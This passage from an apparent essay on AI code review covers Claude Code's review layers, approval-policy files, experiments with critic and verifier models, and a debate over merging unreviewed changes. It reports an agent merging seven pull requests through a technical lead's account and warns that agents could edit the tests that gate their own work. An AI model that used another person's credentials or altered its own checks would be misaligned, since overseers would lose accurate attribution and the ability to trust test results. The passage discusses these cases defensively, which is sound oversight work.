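- New features start behind a flag, a switch that can turn them off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use them first, and the release to customers is gradual.

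The vote can only discard findings, so it reduces false blocks but can't catch a bug that none of the first agents reported. The blogger paddo (2026) objects in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that every reviewer in the process is Claude, so the verifiers may also share the first agents' mistakes.

To test that objection, he searched his own logs for changes that a Codex, Grok or Gemini model had reviewed after Claude. In 29 of 51 such reviews, the second model found a serious bug that Claude then confirmed. He calls the numbers rough. One pull request accounts for 12 of the 29, and some of the bugs came from edits made between the two reviews. A second review by Claude might also have found some of the same bugs, but his logs don't have that comparison, so they don't show how much changing the model contributed.

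paddo admires two other parts of the process. After one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, the team limited the reviewer to three, after which it asks the author to rethink the change. The team also turns every past incident into a test for the reviewer and drops any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model that doesn't raise its score.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20%.

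Other things besides the review process changed in those months. Anthropic's models improved, and paddo was already describing his work with the new Opus 5.5 by 27 September. Better models write fewer bugs as well as finding more of them. The changes may also have become smaller or more routine as their number grew, and smaller changes would probably be reverted less often. A team can also switch off a faulty feature with a feature flag instead of reverting the pull request that added it. The share of changes that are reverted could therefore fall even if the share that are faulty did not.

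Model review was also in use before June. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that the company ran it on nearly every pull request and that the share receiving substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%, though this doesn't measure how many bugs the reviews caught. So the results are good evidence that a team can merge far more code while keeping reverts under control, but they don't show which layer of checks was responsible.

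### Risk tiers in a policy file

Anthropic now sells a version of these tiers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a team writes a policy file that sets how many people have to approve a change and whether Claude may approve it. A rule can depend on the files involved, on facts such as the number of lines changed, or on a classifier's answer to a question such as how risky the change is. For the backup example, a rule could look like this:

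```
- purpose: "Shared database settings need two people."
  paths: ["infra/databases/**"]
  verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
```

When several rules match, the strictest applies. The system reads the policy from the main codebase, so a pull request can't relax the rules for its own approval. A team can start in "observe mode", which reports what the policy would decide without enforcing it. The team can then compare the tiers with its past incidents before relying on them.

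A rule based on file paths would send the backup edit to a second person, but one based on size might not. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026), a study of agents' pull requests, suggests that teams might review those above a certain number of files or changed lines and let low-risk ones merge directly. The backup edit changes one number in one file, so it would be in the lowest tier by size.

The `seats` number in the policy can also require less review than it seems to. The author can fill one of the seats, so `seats: 1` doesn't require anyone else to review the change. With `seats: 0`, a change by a bot can merge with no person involved. If GitHub's own rules require one approval, Claude's can count. Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed, unless the policy requires a review first.

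Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* therefore recommends assigning every path a human code owner and requiring that owner's approval. It also advises teams to cancel approvals when new commits arrive, turn off the option to bypass the rules, and keep the owners' credentials away from agents.

*Who Approved This?* (2026) shows why the credentials an agent uses to merge matter. At a financial technology startup, agents had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the one below. An engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. An agent then used the technical lead's account to merge the upper seven downwards in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request in the stack, so six of the seven approvals were for versions that no longer existed. GitHub cancelled the approval on the bottom pull request, and a person had to approve the combined change before it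 reached the main codebase. But the history still attributes the seven merges to the technical lead, who hadn't made them.

The automated checks need protection as well. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) points out that if an agent edits the file that defines the tests for its own pull request, a passing result is no longer independent evidence. Anthropic's `/ship` command, which opens a pull request and works on the resulting failures and comments, won't commit edits to the directories that hold a project's workflows and approval policy. The developer has to commit those by hand (Osmani, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, 2026).

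### Seventeen ways to add a check

An experiment can separate the effects of different layers of checking, which companies' accounts can't do. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of checking an agent's work before the agent finishes. They ran seven coding models, all from Chinese developers, on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and SWE-bench Verified. Without any added check, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

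The 17 designs fall into four groups. The table shows each group's range of average gains, in percentage points, and its cost relative to running the agent alone.

| Type of check | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start to verify the work | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders while the agent works | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× |
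| Sending the agent back to check when it tries to finish | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.60–1.76× if the software rejects the work | 1.48–1.56× if the software rejects the work |
| Review by a separate model | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× |

Review by a separate model gave the most reliable gains at a modest cost. The critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, was cheaper than most of the coding models and started in a fresh conversation. It could run code but not edit the work, and it sent its findings back to the agent. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern for dates in a log, tested it and declared the work finished. The critic then tested the pattern on a line with the date before the network address, which the pattern missed, and the agent fixed the pattern.

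Rejecting the agent's first attempt cost more because the agent, which is the expensive model, had to run again. On SWE-bench, the best design of this kind gained 6.2 points, almost as much as the best critic's 6.6, but cost about 1.5 times as much as running the agent alone.

Some critics also received the full record of the agent's work. This helped on Terminal-Bench but not consistently on the other tasks, and it raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43%. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic only the task and the changes.

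Extra rounds of review had diminishing returns. On Terminal-Bench, accuracy was 62.7% with one round, 65.6% with two and 66.1% with four, which suggests that the Claude Code team's limit of three rounds loses little accuracy. Four critics working in parallel reached 65.8% and cost 19% less than four rounds in a row.

The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. One critic design raised Qwen3.7-Max's score on Terminal-Bench by 19 points and lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's by about one. Each model made fewer than 100 attempts per design on each benchmark, so chance could explain many of these differences. The study measured finished work after the agent had responded to the critic, rather than how often the critic would wrongly approve or block a change at a merge gate.

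The gains also depend on which model makes the repairs. In Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), one agent wrote the code, a second reviewed it and a third fixed what the reviewer had found. The average score didn't change significantly, and weaker fixers could damage correct code. Sending the findings back to the agent that wrote the code, as in Zhang's experiment, avoids handing the repair to a weaker model.

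### Reviewing only the important steps

A reviewer can also help while the agent is still working, but reviewing every step is expensive. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (4 billion parameters) to identify which steps need a closer look. The model scores each action the agent proposes, and the action runs if its score is high. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives, the model scores those too, and the best one runs. Auto mode's two-stage classifier works similarly, but it checks whether an action is permitted rather than whether it advances the task.

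The researchers tested it on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent.

| Method | Tasks solved | Steps with alternatives compared | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 75.47% | 0% | 1.00× |
| The agent's own model compares actions at every step | 75.27% | 100% | 3.35× |
| An untrained small model compares actions at every step | 76.40% | 100% | 2.26× |
| SWE-Verifier | 77.20% | 3.43% | 1.09× |

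Comparing alternatives at every step cost two to three times as much and brought little or no improvement. SWE-Verifier did slightly better by comparing them at about one step in 29. It raised the share of tasks solved by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was not used in training, from 72.60% to 74.27% at 1.13 times the cost.

These gains amount to eight or nine tasks in 500, and results varied by about a percentage point between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The saving compared with reviewing every step is much clearer. But the cost figures leave out the small model, which scores every action, so the true overhead is somewhat higher.

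In an earlier trial, comparing alternatives at every fifth step didn't help, and the agent solved 75.0% of tasks. Comparing them only in the closing phase, when the agent was about to submit its work, involved just 4% of the steps, and the agent solved 76.6%. Each result comes from a single run, but a team that can run only one review per task still has some reason to do it just before the agent submits.

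A step that advances the task can still be something the user would forbid. Deleting a database might let a deployment succeed and earn a high score, so SWE-Verifier doesn't replace a check on dangerous actions.

### Merging with no human reader

When a classifier can set the number of approvals to zero, some changes reach production without anyone reading them. Engineers disagree strongly about whether that is acceptable.

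*Collaborator or Assistant?* found that only 0.07% of pull requests in the public projects it studied were merged fully automatically. But a person can merge a pull request without reading the code. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* found that 43.1% to 56.2% of agents' pull requests that changed both application code and infrastructure were merged without human inspection.

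The best argument for merging some changes unread is that the human review they would otherwise get is often careless. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 merged pull requests and found that 62% of approvals contained no words and that only one pull request in 23 received a request for changes. It also found 509 approvals that came faster than anyone could have read the diff. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes reviewers on the code, and someone can read carefully without leaving a comment. Still, its figures are consistent with Anthropic's finding that people approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. Osmani, citing data from Faros AI, another vendor, reports that the number of pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3% as teams adopted AI, though nobody had decided to stop reviewing. A written policy that exempts low-risk changes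 from review would at least make that choice deliberate, and it would leave reviewers more time for the risky ones.

Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, adds that the author is responsible for a change, and that a colleague who reads it is unlikely to find much if the author understands what it does and has already used agents to look for bugs. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, goes further and no longer reads code. He sets the task and its limits, has agents produce evidence that the work is correct, and uses another model to look for flaws in that evidence. Some company results also suggest that teams can rely less on human review. Deitke (2026), in *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI*, reports that a bot that assesses the risk of pull requests helped Duolingo cut the time to merge from 18 hours to 12 with no rise in defects.

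The best argument for keeping a human reviewer is that automated checks compare a change with written requirements, and the most serious mistakes often concern things nobody thought to write down. Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine whose open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports still seeing a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or one that nobody has. He knows of no valuable production system that agents have built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review.

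Review also spreads knowledge of the code, which Wang calls the second job of code review. Adams and colleagues warn that losing this shared knowledge could become more serious as automation expands. Nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete mental model of its codebase any more, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). This may become a problem if automated repairs fail and a person has to find the fault.

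The two sides partly describe different situations. Lamb receives changes from strangers, many of whom probably typed a short prompt and didn't read the result. Meta and Anthropic know who is responsible for each change, and they can undo most mistakes quickly. Cate (2026) notes in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* that most teams are in a harder position than a company that builds everything with agents from the start, because their people and agents work on the same code.

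Both sides also make exceptions. Bronsdon would still have people read critical code, and the Claude Code team always requires a person to review changes to billing, the program that updates the product and the files that control its tests. The case for unread merges is strongest where a mistake is easy to reverse, such as in a log message or a feature behind a flag, and weakest for irreversible changes like the backup edit. The classifier therefore has to put irreversible changes in the right tier, because one wrongly marked as low-risk would be merged without a person reading it.

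A team can measure how often that happens by having an engineer carefully read a random tenth of the changes in its unread tier. In the invented week above, that would be 35 of the 350 changes, at a cost of $875. If the engineer found no serious problems in three weeks, the team could be fairly confident that fewer than about 3% of its unread changes contain one that a careful reader would notice. Whether 3% is low enough depends on what those changes can break.
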